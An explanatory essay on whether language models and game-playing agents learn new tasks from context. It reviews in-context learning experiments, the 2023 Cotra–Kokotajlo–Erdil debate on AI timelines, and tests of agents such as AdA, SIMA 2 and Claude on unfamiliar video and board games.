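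Training on more varied tasks can thus lead a model to learn a general method, rather than only to recognize tasks it has seen, as it does with narrower training. This makes it more plausible that language models, which train on extremely varied text, also learn some general methods. But every new task in this experiment was another linear function of eight numbers, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks.

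Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested models on kinds of functions that were not in their training data. A model trained on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves identified the right family and predicted well when the examples in the prompt came from either one, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, with both contributing substantially. A model trained on linear functions with only two non-zero coefficients out of 20 also did badly when all 20 were non-zero.

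Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that the impressive learning of large models may also come more from the breadth of their training data than from any general ability to learn. Their model is limited evidence for this because it had 9.5 million parameters, about 18,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and had seen only two families of function in the mixture of lines and waves. If a model needs thousands of training tasks to generalise to new values of w, it may also need to train on many families of function to generalise to new ones.

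Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) later measured how much of the range of tasks training has to cover for a model to handle the rest, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They treated each linear task as a direction in ten-dimensional space, trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed axis, and tested them on all directions. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on directions inside the trained region. Above it, they did about equally well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the axis. With noisy data, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

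This is real generalisation, because some test tasks were up to 60 degrees away from anything in the training data. But in ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of the axis contains about 94% of all directions, and the region within 135 degrees contains over 99%, so the models could handle every task only after training had covered nearly all of them. Models trained only within 45 degrees of the axis, less than 1% of all directions, still generalised to some extent.

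These experiments fit Patel's suspicion that better training data explains much of the apparent progress in generalisation. They also indicate that broader data can do more than give models extra tasks to memorise, since past a certain point the models solved tasks they had not been trained on. Nobody knows how to measure the equivalent angle for a language model, or what share of human work its training covers.

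### Longer prompts and newer models

GPT-3's prompt could hold 2,048 tokens. By 2024, GPT-4o could take 128,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million, so researchers could include far more examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested both models on ten datasets. On nine of them, Gemini's performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, though less steadily.

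If the examples served only to identify the task, a handful should have been enough, as it was for Min and colleagues. Gemini kept improving with more examples, which suggests that it was getting further information from them. But it was not learning very efficiently, because on a logarithmic curve, going from 100 examples to 1,000 brings only as much improvement as going from 10 to 100. A longer list is also more likely to contain an example that closely resembles the question, so a model could improve by finding that example and copying its answer.

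Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that language models rely heavily on this kind of matching. They compared ordinary few-shot prompts with a procedure in which the model first writes a general rule from the examples alone, then applies it to the question. On one group of tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of language problems, GPT-5 scored 80.3% with ordinary prompts and 63.0% with written rules. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 84.7% to 76.0%.

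We might expect a model that had worked out the rule to do better than this, but putting a rule into words is a separate skill, and people who speak a language fluently often can't explain its grammar. The results were also mixed, since written rules raised GPT-5's score from 85.5% to 97.9% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write better rules. They rewarded it mainly when a second model with fixed weights answered correctly by following those rules. On BIG-Bench tasks held out of this training, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 63.0%. Training Qwen3-4B with the MetaICL method instead lowered its accuracy to 28.7%. Meta-learning can therefore work on a modest scale, at least when the training rewards a model for finding a rule that another model can use.

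We can't tell from these scores how well GPT-5 or Gemini learns unfamiliar rules. The researchers held tasks out of their own training, but BIG-Bench is public, and OpenAI and Google may have trained on it. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task that is new to one stage of training may be familiar from another. Better tests need material that the model cannot have practised, such as the grammar of a rarely written language, disguised puzzles or the abstract puzzles of ARC.

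### What a few-shot score can show

A few-shot score shows how well a model does a task when it has examples, which may be all that an employer needs to know. Comparing it with the zero-shot score shows how much the examples contributed. Examples raised GPT-3's score by 7 points on trivia, to 71%, and by 59 points on removing symbols, to 67%.

Even a large gain from examples may come from the model recognizing a task it learned in training, because a model can fail a zero-shot test by misinterpreting the instruction. The evidence for learning from the prompt is stronger when accuracy keeps rising with more examples or when the model follows a rule that contradicts its training, and strongest when the training data contained nothing like the rule.

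For a forecaster who thinks transformative AI must learn new skills, a high score on a familiar kind of task is almost no evidence either way, because a model could get it whether or not it can learn. Success with a truly new rule would be stronger evidence, but it would still matter how long a person needs to learn the same rule. That success also wouldn't show how much text the model needed in pre-training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledges that GPT-3 had been trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime before it could learn anything from ten examples.

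## The 2023 debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

The GPT-3 results did not settle how much a language model learns from its prompt, and forecasters were still arguing about it in November 2023, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, hosted a three-hour written debate on AI timelines between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Cotra described an AI that quickly learns an unfamiliar type of video game and asked Erdil how seeing one would change his forecast. He answered before anyone had built such a system, so he couldn't adjust his answer to fit the result.

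### Three forecasts from one framework

The debaters forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely.

| Forecaster | Employer in 2023 | Median wait | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | 13 years | 2037 |
| Erdil | Epoch | 40 years | 2065 |

The question is about what AI could do, and employers might take longer to adopt it. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take a few years, perhaps ten, to transform the economy. The debaters also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy, which is closer to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Erdil's median forecast for that was 2177.

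All three took Cotra's computation-based framework seriously, particularly Davidson's extended version. Kokotajlo's date was earlier mainly because he thought a transformative model would need far less training computation. He gave less weight than Cotra to the comparison with the brain, and he expected nearly all of the training to have a short horizon. For example, he suggested 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about 12 days). If predicting the next moment takes one subjective second, each part comes to 10¹⁴ subjective seconds, so adding the long tasks only doubles the computation. Making all 100 trillion data points that long would multiply the original computation by a million. Cotra had adopted much the same view of training in 2022.

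Erdil was less sure of Davidson's model, giving a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think it had captured most of what mattered. If he had been certain of that, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra about remote jobs. But if the model was missing something important, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

### The dispute over in-context learning

Cotra thought in-context learning was "pretty bad" and not improving very much. Kokotajlo said he would bet that GPT-4 was far better at it than GPT-3, and asked why it needed to improve further.

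Cotra replied that people had overrated GPT-3's in-context learning. When it translated English to French, for example, GPT-3 "learned" from its prompt only which task it was doing. She agreed that GPT-4 was much better, since a user could teach it a conversational game such as French Toast, assuming it had not already seen the game in training. But she thought its in-context learning was still well below human level, while some of its other skills were above human level. She suspected that this weakness explained why AI agents tested by ARC Evals, now called METR, had failed at tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

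Translation was a convenient example for Cotra because it is one of the clearest cases of task recognition. Wei and colleagues' results with reversed labels are harder to explain that way. But her conclusion didn't depend on the example. A person can grasp the rules in those experiments in a minute or so, while an AI in a remote job would have to learn things that take a new employee weeks.

Kokotajlo based his reply on GPT-4's coding ability. He asked what separated GPT-4 from an AI that could do the work of a remote OpenAI engineer while thinking ten times as fast. He doubted that closing the gap would take ten years, or 10,000 times more training computation. He found the general argument about in-context learning plausible, but when he thought concretely about how AI research might speed up, a speedup still seemed likely soon.

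Cotra thought a 10,000-fold gap was about right because it was less than two generations of GPT models. Since 2020 she had repeatedly expected impressive laboratory results to produce economic value sooner than they did. Kokotajlo attributed these delays to the time companies take to turn a capable model into a product, rather than to the models being less capable than they seemed. He expected AI companies to use AI engineers in their own work much sooner than the rest of the economy would, and Cotra agreed.

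Kokotajlo's reply shows that an AI might do valuable work without good in-context learning, not that in-context learning was good. GPT-4 learned to code from the vast amount of code in its training data, so its skill is compatible with Cotra's claims about learning from prompts. The disagreement is about how much of an engineer's job consists of skills that training can supply, and how much of absorbing new information, such as an unfamiliar codebase or the surprising result of last week's experiment. Neither had measured this, and Cotra accepted Kokotajlo's suggestion that they agreed qualitatively but not quantitatively.

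### Grizzly bears that write code

Cotra used the term "savannah-to-boardroom" generalisation for transfer like that from hunting antelope to running companies, a comparison she borrowed from Yudkowsky. Habryka assumed that she expected AI to achieve this within a decade, but she was unsure and leaned slightly towards thinking it would not. She thought people with short timelines discussed the problem too little, although she did not consider it decisive.

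Her reason was that transformative AI could be a specialist. Evolution gave grizzly bears instincts for catching salmon, and Cotra expected training to give the first AI that could replace an OpenAI engineer similar instincts for coding. She doubted that this AI would learn to catch antelope very quickly if someone gave it a body and put it on the savannah. By contrast, a Stone Age baby brought to the present could grow up and learn to code.

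Her argument has three steps:

1. Developers can train AI directly to do machine learning research and engineering, even if it transfers skills much less well than people do.
2. This AI will greatly speed up AI research.
3. Faster research will soon produce the abilities that are still missing, including human-like transfer.

Cotra expected only a few years between the first such specialists and systems that met every plausible definition of AGI. The conclusion follows if all three steps are true, but each is open to doubt.

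The bear comparison suggests a problem with the first step. Salmon behave much the same from one generation to the next, so a bear can rely on instinct. But AI research keeps changing, and a model doing it has to work with methods that didn't exist when its training ended. Cotra recognised this and expected many small problems whenever a model had to understand a new development and respond intelligently. Developers can retrain a model on recent work, which should help with discoveries already written up but won't help with one the model is still making.

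On the second step, Habryka asked how much extra engineers would help if progress came mostly from computing power. Kokotajlo attributed about half of past progress to better algorithms. He thought the AI engineers he had described could make OpenAI's work on algorithms go about ten times faster, while its computing power would grow no faster than before. Overall progress would then be about 5.5 times as fast, with half of it going at ten times the old speed and half at the old speed. Erdil thought better algorithms had contributed significantly less than computing power, which would make the gain smaller. Cotra didn't expect the first AI engineers to speed up even the work on algorithms tenfold, because companies would need time to reorganise around them.

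The third step matters most for the debaters' question. Most remote workers don't do AI research, so an AI that could do only that would fall far short of replacing 99% of them. It would have to help build other systems that could replace them. This may well happen, but the bear comparison isn't evidence for it, because it only shows that a specialist can be very good at one thing.

Erdil also doubted that AI would develop in this order. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which an AI did basically all the work at the company that made it, and Erdil took this to mean that AGI had almost certainly arrived. Cotra pointed out that the AI might be doing only the research. Erdil said he didn't expect a system that could automate AI research but not the other work of running an AI company, and that if one did appear, it would change his forecast only slightly or not at all. Cotra saw automated research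 as an early step towards general ability, whereas Erdil expected the two to arrive more or less together.

### Erdil's case for persistent gaps

Erdil expected training runs to reach between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years, after which limits on the supply of chips would slow growth. He thought that by then AI might have won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year. He expected the AI industry to be valuable in the way the technology industry already was, but not to transform the economy.

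Erdil held this view because he didn't believe that a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP could take over most human work, not because he expected a shortage of computation. Cotra's median for short-horizon training was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would bring that within reach of the largest training runs Erdil expected. When Cotra asked whether he doubted such a model because of weak transfer, he said that was an important part of it.

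Erdil expected future systems to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others. An AI engineer might lose track of a long chain of reasoning, fail to fix complex code that ran badly, or judge poorly which research was worth doing. Another system might pass for a person in casual conversation but be unable to do an ordinary job. His main example from 2023 was that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe, even though its training data might well have contained the complete solution. This was weak evidence because he had it second-hand. Habryka suggested that GPT-4 might struggle with the game only when it was laid out as text. Erdil answered with a Twitter post saying that the version with vision couldn't play either, though he hadn't checked the claim.

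Erdil's broader reason was that he distrusted arguments with extraordinary conclusions, including his own. He thought it quite plausible that the computation framework was missing something important, even though any particular flaw he could name was unlikely to be the real one. For example, he had once regarded Cotra's estimate based on the whole of evolution as a solid upper limit. He later realised he had missed a correction for the fact that we could only ask the question if intelligence had evolved, though the correction turned out to make little difference.

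The debaters also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. To allow for it, Erdil would lengthen a forecast by some multiple, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, to allow for the unexpected. This argument is fair for forecasts of computing power but less convincing for forecasts of AI that can do people's jobs. Nobody had measured a trend that led directly from computing power to such AI, so Kokotajlo had to imagine the steps in between.

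Cotra also argued that if someone expects transformative AI in four years, doubts about in-context learning or anything else will mostly push the forecast later, because it has little room to move earlier. Erdil asked why this wouldn't also apply to a forecast of 20 years. Cotra replied that there were many more examples of large changes across society taking 20 years than taking four.

Erdil's examples support the claim that AI's abilities are uneven, but they don't show how long the gaps will last. He expected better hardware, better algorithms and a "boring process of engineering" to close the gaps gradually. Kokotajlo asked why that should take another 30 years after 2030 rather than three or 300. Erdil said his median was hard to justify and basically reflected the odds he would bet at. His argument therefore gives good support for a wide distribution, but much weaker support for a median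 around 2065.

Erdil had guessed that AI might win Olympiad gold in about five years, but it took less than two, as Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, notes. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, he cut his median wait from 40 years to 30. The medal is only weak evidence against his view of the gaps, however, because he had always expected AI to win one while still being unable to do many ordinary jobs.

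### The unseen video game

Cotra asked Erdil to imagine developers using reinforcement learning to train an AI to learn new video games. In each training episode, the AI would try to play a game it had never seen, and its reward would be its score. The games might include platformers (in which the player runs and jumps through obstacles), point-and-click adventures and visual novels. After training, the developers would show it a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never encountered. Cotra asked how Erdil would respond if, in 2025, he saw the AI become decent at the shooter after about a subjective hour of trying things out.

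The demonstration combines several of the abilities that forecasters disagree about. The training is meta-learning, because the AI practises learning games instead of perfecting one. The one-hour limit tests sample efficiency, and the change of genre tests transfer. Compared with the video game test Cotra had named in 2022, this one allows less time and requires a different type of game.

Cotra's test was still too vague to settle a bet. She didn't define "decent", and "a subjective hour" could mean very different amounts of experience. At human reading speed, an hour is roughly 13,000 words, or 18,000 tokens. Planned Obsolescence argues that the fairest comparison is how much computation a person and an AI need to reach the same standard. It puts a child's brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a leading model at about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. On those estimates, an hour of human play uses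 as much computation as a model uses on nine million tokens, 500 times the figure based on reading speed, so an AI could fail the test under one definition of the hour and easily pass under the other.

Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, a public prediction market based on Cotra's question, made some of its terms more precise. Before 2026, an AI had to reach human level at a new type of game after one hour. If the result was unclear, three people who knew the game would decide. Traders put the chance at 39% in April 2025 and 26% in July.

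The market also changed the test by not requiring reinforcement learning or any earlier practice with games, and by counting success at a single new type of game. A language model that had read thousands of guides to shooters could therefore qualify by succeeding at one, as long as it had never played a shooter before. That would be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence of transfer than Cotra had in mind, because the model would already know a great deal about the genre. One trader on Manifold thought the task was so hard that only an AGI could do it. If so, forecasters would learn little from a success about when AGI would arrive, because it would already exist.

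Later evidence on learning from practice has been mixed. In July 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little sign that AI systems learned from playing a complex board game repeatedly.

### Why the same result would affect them differently

Erdil said that seeing the demonstration would probably move him substantially towards Cotra's view. In his closing summary, Habryka added that Cotra would move towards Kokotajlo's timeline if she saw "extreme transfer", but that Kokotajlo didn't consider such transfer a crux. In his introduction, Habryka had instead written that substantially better transfer would greatly shorten all three debaters' timelines. The closing summary is more reliable on this point because all three debaters approved it.

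Erdil would shorten his timeline because the demonstration would remove one of his main reasons for thinking that more computation wouldn't be enough. His forecast, which has a median of 40 years, can be treated as an even mixture of Cotra's and a much slower one. Cotra gave a 15% chance that transformative AI would take at least 40 years, so she thought it had about an 85% chance of arriving sooner. For the mixture to reach 50% at 40 years, the chance in the slower forecast must be only about 15% by then.

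Suppose the demonstration raised Erdil's confidence in the computation framework from 50% to 80%. His odds would go from 1:1 to 4:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of four. If Cotra's remaining probability is spread evenly between 13 and 40 years, Erdil's median wait would fall from 40 years to about 20. He would need to become almost certain of the framework to reach Cotra's median of 13 years.

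For Cotra, weak transfer only added to the work that developers would have to do. If AI could learn unfamiliar things quickly, much of that work would be unnecessary. She gave a 25% chance to AI arriving about as soon as Kokotajlo expected, and he gave 50%. She described the difference as one bit of evidence, meaning a doubling of the probability. In odds it is slightly more, since going from 1:3 to 1:1 takes a likelihood ratio of three. Her probability was spread over such a long period that fairly modest evidence could bring her median forward by nine years.

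Kokotajlo expected coding specialists to speed up AI research whether or not their skills transferred widely. He thought the main obstacles over the next five years might be tedious engineering and AI companies' lack of conviction. A system that mastered a shooter game would make him a little more optimistic about the engineering, since an AI that learns quickly needs less help. But his forecast was already so early that it could not get much earlier.

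The video game alone is less certain to be enough for Cotra. She had agreed to a statement about extreme transfer, and the step from platformers to shooters is much smaller than from the savannah to the boardroom. Both kinds of game involve moving a character around a screen, avoiding danger and scoring points. When Kokotajlo's scenario included an AI that could play some games on the first try, she asked what it had trained on and how far the transfer was.

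If Cotra did come to expect transformative AI by 2027, as Kokotajlo did, her reason would be that AI had turned out to have human-like transfer, whereas he thought transformative AI didn't need it.

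## AI agents in video games they were not trained on

None of the leading game-playing agents has clearly passed the test Cotra described in 2023, in which an AI learns an unfamiliar type of video game in about an hour. Several have met part of it. One agent learned new tasks within minutes, but only in a world much like the one it trained in. Another could follow instructions in commercial games it had never seen, but it got much better at them only after DeepMind retrained it. By 2026, language models were finishing long games without special training, though people had been writing about those games for decades.

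### An agent that adapts within minutes

Cotra described her test in November 2023, but DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already trained an agent in much the way she proposed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (January 2023) presented the agent, called AdA for "adaptive agent".

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of simple coloured objects. Software generates the landscapes, the goals and the rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, the two might vanish and other objects appear in their place. AdA can't see some of the rules, so it has to experiment to find out which combinations are useful and which make the goal impossible to reach.

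During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory of earlier ones, so it could earn more reward by using the first attempts to work out the rules, a form of meta-learning. DeepMind drew the tasks from a pool of 25 billion and concentrated on those at the edge of AdA's ability. Training ran for 100 billion steps, or over 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second.

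DeepMind then fixed the weights and gave AdA 1,000 tasks it had not seen. On over 80% of them, its score rose with further attempts. The researchers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the people did. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a better comparison than the scores themselves. AdA had at most 13 attempts at a task in these tests, or less than nine minutes of play, which is well within Cotra's time limit.

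But AdA did not show the transfer she asked for. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the 30 handmade ones took place in the same simulated world. One of the few tasks that people could solve and AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand. A single failure is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if AdA could learn quickly only within the range of its training. More varied training also helped. AdA did better after training on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, much as the small models in Raventós and colleagues' experiment generalised only after training on thousands of tasks.

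AdA is also evidence about how much compute it takes to train a quick learner, although its training episodes lasted at most four minutes, far shorter than those Cotra had in mind in 2020. Its results show that meta-learning can work for skills that take minutes to learn, but not how much compute is needed for skills that take longer to learn.

### SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind trained its next agent, SIMA, on commercial games, which differ from one another far more than XLand's tasks do. SIMA flew between planets in No Man's Sky, for example, and played a destructive goat in Goat Simulator 3. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes how SIMA learned to imitate people from recordings of their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements as they played seven commercial games and four research simulations. SIMA followed typed instructions, mostly ones that take less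 than about ten seconds to carry out.

In a game left out of its training, SIMA did almost as well as an agent trained only on that game. This is weak evidence of transfer if the specialized agent played poorly. DeepMind later tested SIMA more strictly in two other unfamiliar games. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the original SIMA could do little in the first game beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In the second, Minecraft, it completed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

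SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini language model that DeepMind fine-tuned on human gameplay and then trained further by reinforcement learning. This training used three research simulations and seven commercial games, nearly the same ones used to train the original SIMA. DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in four settings that were not part of this training.

| Held-out setting | What SIMA 2 did | People new to the game |
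|---|---|---|
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | Beat SIMA by over 10 points | About 32% success on 25 tasks |
| Minecraft, 50 types of task | Completed 26 types | About 19% success on 16 tasks |
| The Gunk, an action-adventure platformer | Played the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions | Not tested |
| Realistic scenes generated by another AI, Genie 3 | Found its way to named objects and places | Not tested |

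DeepMind suggests that SIMA 2's performance on its first attempts at an unfamiliar game is approaching a person's, but warns against overinterpreting the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored badly. People also learned so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks, so DeepMind used only their first attempts. This is a fair comparison of beginners, but it leaves out the learning that Cotra wanted to test.

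SIMA 2 did improve with practice, but only through retraining, which changed its weights. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks, another scored SIMA 2's attempts out of 100, and DeepMind trained the agent on the results. At first it succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. In a separate run, the retrained agent built a shelter within an hour while a person told it what to do next. That hour is not comparable to the hour in Cotra's test, because the agent had already practised the game during retraining, and she asked about "sample-efficient in-context learning", which rules out retraining.

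SIMA 2 is poorly equipped to learn within a session. It has to react quickly, so DeepMind gave it a short memory and built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, which is faster than Gemini Pro but generally less capable. Because SIMA 2 soon forgets what it has tried, it can't learn much from an hour of play.

The games were also not entirely new to SIMA 2. ASKA involves gathering resources, crafting tools, building and fighting. SIMA 2 had trained on Valheim, another survival game with a Norse setting, and that experience would help in ASKA. Minecraft looks quite different, but Gemini had learned from the large amount of writing about it online. DeepMind chose ASKA partly because it only came out in June 2024, which left less time for such material to build up.

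The Gunk comes closest to being a new type of game for SIMA 2, which had trained mainly on open-world games. It follows a story and gives the player a suction device to clean up a planet. The agent inferred from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down the mouse button. This is a good example of an agent handling something new, but DeepMind gave no score, and a person directed the agent throughout.

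Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the games used to train SIMA 2, and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after DeepMind had worked on the prompts. Pre-training on text and images therefore transferred poorly to moving around and acting in a game, and SIMA 2 gained most of that ability from direct training on other games. This modestly supports forecasters who expect AI systems to gain most of their abilities from direct training.

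### Language models that finish long games

Six months after *SIMA 2* appeared, general-purpose language models were finishing games that take people dozens of hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. In January, Cotra had given an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI with no special fine-tuning and only a generic harness would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In August she judged on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that this had already happened.

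Fable took about as long as a child might, and Cotra thinks it used much less computation. But its training data probably included many of the Pokémon guides that players have written since the 1990s. The result shows that a language model can keep making progress through a very long game, which is useful. It doesn't show how well the model would learn an unfamiliar game, or whether its play improved during this one.

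Cotra tried to exclude such guides in her harder forecast. She gave a 20% chance that an AI would win Slay the Spire 2, a card game, as often as a top player with 50 hours' experience. She specified the sequel because a model had probably memorised less about it. By August no AI had come close. Agents using a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

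A test by Epoch AI using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game, separates learning from prior knowledge better. The game is played almost entirely with cards, so an AI can play it in text, with no time limit on moves. Epoch gave the models the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, then had them play the same part of the game up to 30 times. It told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes. A person takes two to four hours per playthrough, so 30 playthroughs are equivalent to 60 to 120 hours of human practice.

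GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve across playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. The newest models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score and they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment.

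Epoch's evidence on human performance is weak. It comes from one expert's recollection of their own experience, and Epoch is guessing that a beginner would score between zero and eight. If that guess is right, the models may beat most people on a first attempt. But the models don't improve afterwards, and Cotra's test was meant to measure the ability to improve. Epoch tried a few other harnesses without much success, though a better one might still be found.

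*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2026) got around this weakness by having a language model write a program that simulates the rules of a game. A conventional planning algorithm then uses the program to search for good moves. The method was tested on ten games, four of them invented for the experiment, and matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. It is a promising way to handle new rules, but the comparison with Gemini doesn't show that it plays at human level. A game like Red Dead Redemption, an open-world western, would also be far harder to simulate.

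In August 2026, DeepMind's *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described what "a truly general gaming agent" would make possible, as something still to come. It announced research in EVE Online, a space game whose thousands of players share one world. DeepMind chose the game because it requires an agent to keep learning and to remember things for longer than current models can.

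### The case that AI still fails at new games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and several colleagues criticized current AI systems in a 2026 paper. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that if a language model plays a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure".

NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* gives a different reason why each of the main methods struggles with unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learning produces agents that play one game superbly after millions or billions of rounds but may fail if the colours on the screen change. Planning algorithms like those used in chess need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games can't provide. Language models learn mainly from text rather than from sequences of actions and their results, and when they do succeed at a game, they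 often rely on software built for it.

Togelius has also helped test these models, as a co-author of *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which adapted an older set of game-playing tests for language models. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said of the models' results on an updated benchmark: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

Gemini's low scores before gameplay training and Epoch's results both support this view. But "almost certain failure" overstates how badly SIMA 2 did, since it could do a fair number of short tasks in ASKA. Some of the evidence for a large gap in learning speed is also weaker than it looks. Popular Science reports that a curiosity-driven agent may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours. On those figures,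 the agent is only about four times slower. Building one agent that can do this in any game is the harder problem.

Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI must beat every game in the top 100 of either Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on those games and only as much playing time as a person needs. They say nobody is close to passing it or even seriously trying. No later result meets that standard, since Pokémon is a single familiar game. However, the test is much harder than Cotra's, so an AI could fail it badly and still pass hers.

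They also apply this to AGI, arguing that an AI that can't handle a new game is unlikely to cope with the real world. Yet they think AI has effectively mastered programming because it trained so extensively on code. They describe programming as a kind of game with clear rules and immediate feedback. If they are right about both, AGI may be far off while AI that can automate AI research is much closer. Kokotajlo could accept everything they say about games without changing his forecast.

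### How forecasters defined success

Several forecasting questions offer criteria for playing an unfamiliar game well. Peter Barnett created the Manifold market on Cotra's test. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten set a broader condition in Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*. A survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included a similar milestone. In contrast, the "weakly general AI" question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, names the game in advance.

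| Test | Games | Practice allowed | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One new type | About a subjective hour | Decent |
| Barnett | One new type | One hour | Human level |
| Alexander | Over half of a wide variety | None beforehand | An amateur who hasn't practised, and improvement at no less than about a tenth of a person's rate |
| Survey of researchers | Any game chosen at random, including difficult ones | Under 10 minutes | Human novice |
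| Metaculus | Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game | Under 100 hours | Explore all 24 rooms |
| Togelius and colleagues | Top 100 on Steam or the App Store | As much as a person needs | Play and win |

Manifold traders' odds on Barnett's question date from before its deadline at the end of 2025, so they don't show how he resolved it. The traders put Alexander's question at 65% in January 2025, 51% in March 2026 and 47% a month later. Their confidence fell even though SIMA 2 came out during that time. Part of the fall may be because less time was left.

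In late July 2026, Metaculus forecast weakly general AI for August 2028. That date depends on several conditions besides the game. Developers also know which game the AI will have to play and can prepare for it, so success would be stronger evidence of sample efficiency than of transfer.

All of these questions are open to argument, and some of the hardest cases involve reaction speed. A language model that takes several seconds to choose a move will lose a shooter even if it understands the game perfectly. Traders on Alexander's market disagree about whether the game may pause while the AI thinks. Cotra's phrase "subjective hour" suggests that she meant time as the AI experiences it rather than clock time, which would allow pauses. But fast reactions are a large part of skill at a shooter, so pausing the game would make the AI's task much easier.

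The harness can also handle too much of the game for the AI. Alexander gives programmers a few days to connect an AI to a game, and one trader pointed out that they could use the time to add an aimbot, a program that aims for the player. Another asked whether the harness could tell the AI where its enemies are. Claude has managed much of a theme park in RollerCoaster Tycoon, but it used an interface that collected the information for it. Even then, it struggled with the layout of the park. SIMA 2 gives clearer evidence of what an AI can do itself, since it sees the same screen as a person and uses a keyboard and mouse.

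Excluding models that have read guides to a game wouldn't be enough to make the comparison with people fair, because human beginners also differ a lot in what they know. One trader noted that an "amateur" could be a seven-year-old or an adult who has spent thousands of hours on similar games. Newly invented games, like those in ARC-AGI-3, at least rule out the possibility that a model has read a guide.

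It is also hard to say what counts as a new type of game. Barnett decided that an AI that had never trained on strategy games would pass if it could play Civilization, even if it got stuck in StarCraft. When a trader asked about an AI that had not trained on any video games, Barnett said any game would count if it was different enough from the training data. For a language model, whether a game counts then depends on whether training on text about it makes it familiar. Alexander's test has a different problem because it draws games at random. A trader suspected that about half the games on Steam are visual novels with little real gameplay, so an AI might do well on the test without being much good at harder games.

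### Whether the forecasts should have moved

AdA met the time limit in Cotra's test but not the requirement to switch to a new genre of game. SIMA 2 attempted something closer to that switch, but it did not learn the new game by playing it for an hour. Erdil had accepted in advance that passing the test would be a reason to move towards Cotra's view. Neither system passed, so he would have needed other grounds for later shortening his timeline.

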